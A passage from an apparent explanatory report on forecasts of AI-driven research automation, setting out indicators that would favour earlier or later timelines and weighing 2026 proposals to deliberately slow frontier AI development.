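Ramez Naam questions how well such measurements apply to real work. He had already made a sceptical case about recursive self-improvement in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He later calculated horizons for employees' tasks at OpenAI and Google. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long, a larger gap than he found for METR's trend.

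A further objection is that AI may learn the easily measured parts of research much faster than the rest. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adds this to a variant of the AI Futures Model by splitting research taste into two parts. "Transfer" is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one. Companies can measure this, so AI can train on it. "Validity" is judging whether the measured gain is worth anything in real use, which is slow and hard to check.

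If transfer and validity both improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the variant predicts TED-AI in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one parameter, which nobody has measured, therefore shifts the forecast by 20 months, though even the later date is early compared with most expert surveys.

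### What to watch next

The observations below would help to separate these views. The thresholds and timings are rough, and several follow from trends already described.

| What to watch | Earlier | Later | When it will be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | About 201 by May 2027 | About 194 by May 2027 | Mid-2027, if Anthropic publishes it |
| Progress at OpenAI and Google | A new speedup without a new kind of training | Both stay on their present trends | After two or three more releases each |
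| Longer task suites | A horizon of one working month by July 2027 | No such horizon until 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| Work that is hard to score | AI improves as fast as on scored tasks | The gap keeps widening | During 2027 |
| Agents learning on the job | An agent improves for months at one employer without people rewriting its notes | Agents keep losing what they learned | Late 2027 or after, since trials take months |
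| Research compute | It grew at its old rate while progress doubled | It grew much faster than before | When a company publishes the figures |
| What Anthropic's staff would give up to keep AI | Most of their colleagues or compute | Less than half | Within weeks of a survey |
| Pretraining loss at OpenAI | About 0.70 by April 2027 | A return to the slow decline before 2026 | With the next few models |
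| Investment | Spending on chips and data centres keeps growing fast | Companies cancel or delay projects | Every quarter, with effects a year or more later |
| Unredacted evidence from Anthropic | It traces large gains in algorithms to AI | It points to a one-time change in training | Unknown |

The index figures start from Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026, at 186.3, and add six months of growth at 29 or 15 points a year. The two predictions are only 7 points apart, so the test's value depends on how noisy the scores are. If the typical error is 3 points, a score of 201 is 15 times as likely under the faster trend as under the slower one. If the error is 6 points, it is twice as likely. Anthropic's models have nearly saturated the benchmarks behind the index, so the larger error may be more realistic.

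A speedup at another company would be stronger evidence, because it couldn't come from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks or its late start with reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right that each company gets one speedup from training reasoning models, OpenAI has already had its speedup and shouldn't have another soon. If AI's help with research is the main cause, OpenAI should speed up too, since its researchers also use agents heavily. OpenAI now publishes its own capability index, which should make such a change easier to see.

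A small set of longer tasks that people have completed would be more convincing than a large set with estimated completion times. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

If agents still can't learn on the job by late 2027, that would be strong evidence for a later TED-AI but weaker evidence for a later SAR. Fast progress on hard-to-score work would shorten the time between the two milestones, which METR's assessment didn't address.

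Data centres already under construction will supply most of the compute for 2027, so a fall in spending would hardly affect a SAR that is less than a year away. If the 2027 forecasts fail, lower spending would matter much more, because slower growth in compute would delay all the later milestones.

Publishing the material Anthropic redacted might settle less than outsiders hope. That material includes the evidence that led METR to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

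Time passing without a milestone is also evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027, with 20 points of that before July. If none has arrived by then, the chance for the rest of the year is 40 / 80, or 50 percent. A forecaster who still says 60 percent in July needs new evidence.

### A deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumed that governments and companies would not deliberately slow AI down, so if they do and no SAR arrives in 2027, the forecast won't have failed. It makes no exception for a chip shortage or a market crash, so a delay from either would count against it.

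It is hard to decide which slowdowns are "substantial". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If a SAR were three such models away, the waits would add six to nine months and could move it from September 2027 to between March and June 2028. Forecasters should say in advance whether such a delay counts as substantial, because otherwise they could excuse almost any miss.

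Amodei's plan is one of several from 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The same day, OpenAI wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that whether to pursue it depends on preserving human control and on democratic choices.

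Amodei's November proposal also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. Lifland and colleagues and Christiano go further and want a pause. ronbodkin suggests a slower process in which people have to understand and take responsibility for the research AI does.

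These proposals would affect timelines differently. A pause would stop progress for a time, while a wait between models would slow each round of the feedback loop. Limits on released models might not slow internal research at all, but they would make public benchmarks a poor guide to it. Flat public benchmark scores would then be weak evidence that AI had stopped improving.

Forecasters can still check a conditional forecast against the period before a slowdown. The forecast was on track if AI was speeding up progress threefold when a pause began, but if the speedup had already faded, the pause would not explain the forecast's failure.

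Predicting whether a slowdown will happen is a separate problem, and AI forecasters have a worse record on it. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's essay correctly anticipated chatbots that write notes to themselves, then agents, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not hold up. Nardo argues that politics now matters more to the outcome and can't be predicted by extending trend lines.

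Uncertainty about a slowdown can affect the overall date as much as technical uncertainty does. If a milestone is 60 percent likely without a slowdown and 10 percent likely with one, raising the chance of a slowdown from 10 to 50 percent lowers the milestone's overall probability from 55 to 35 percent.
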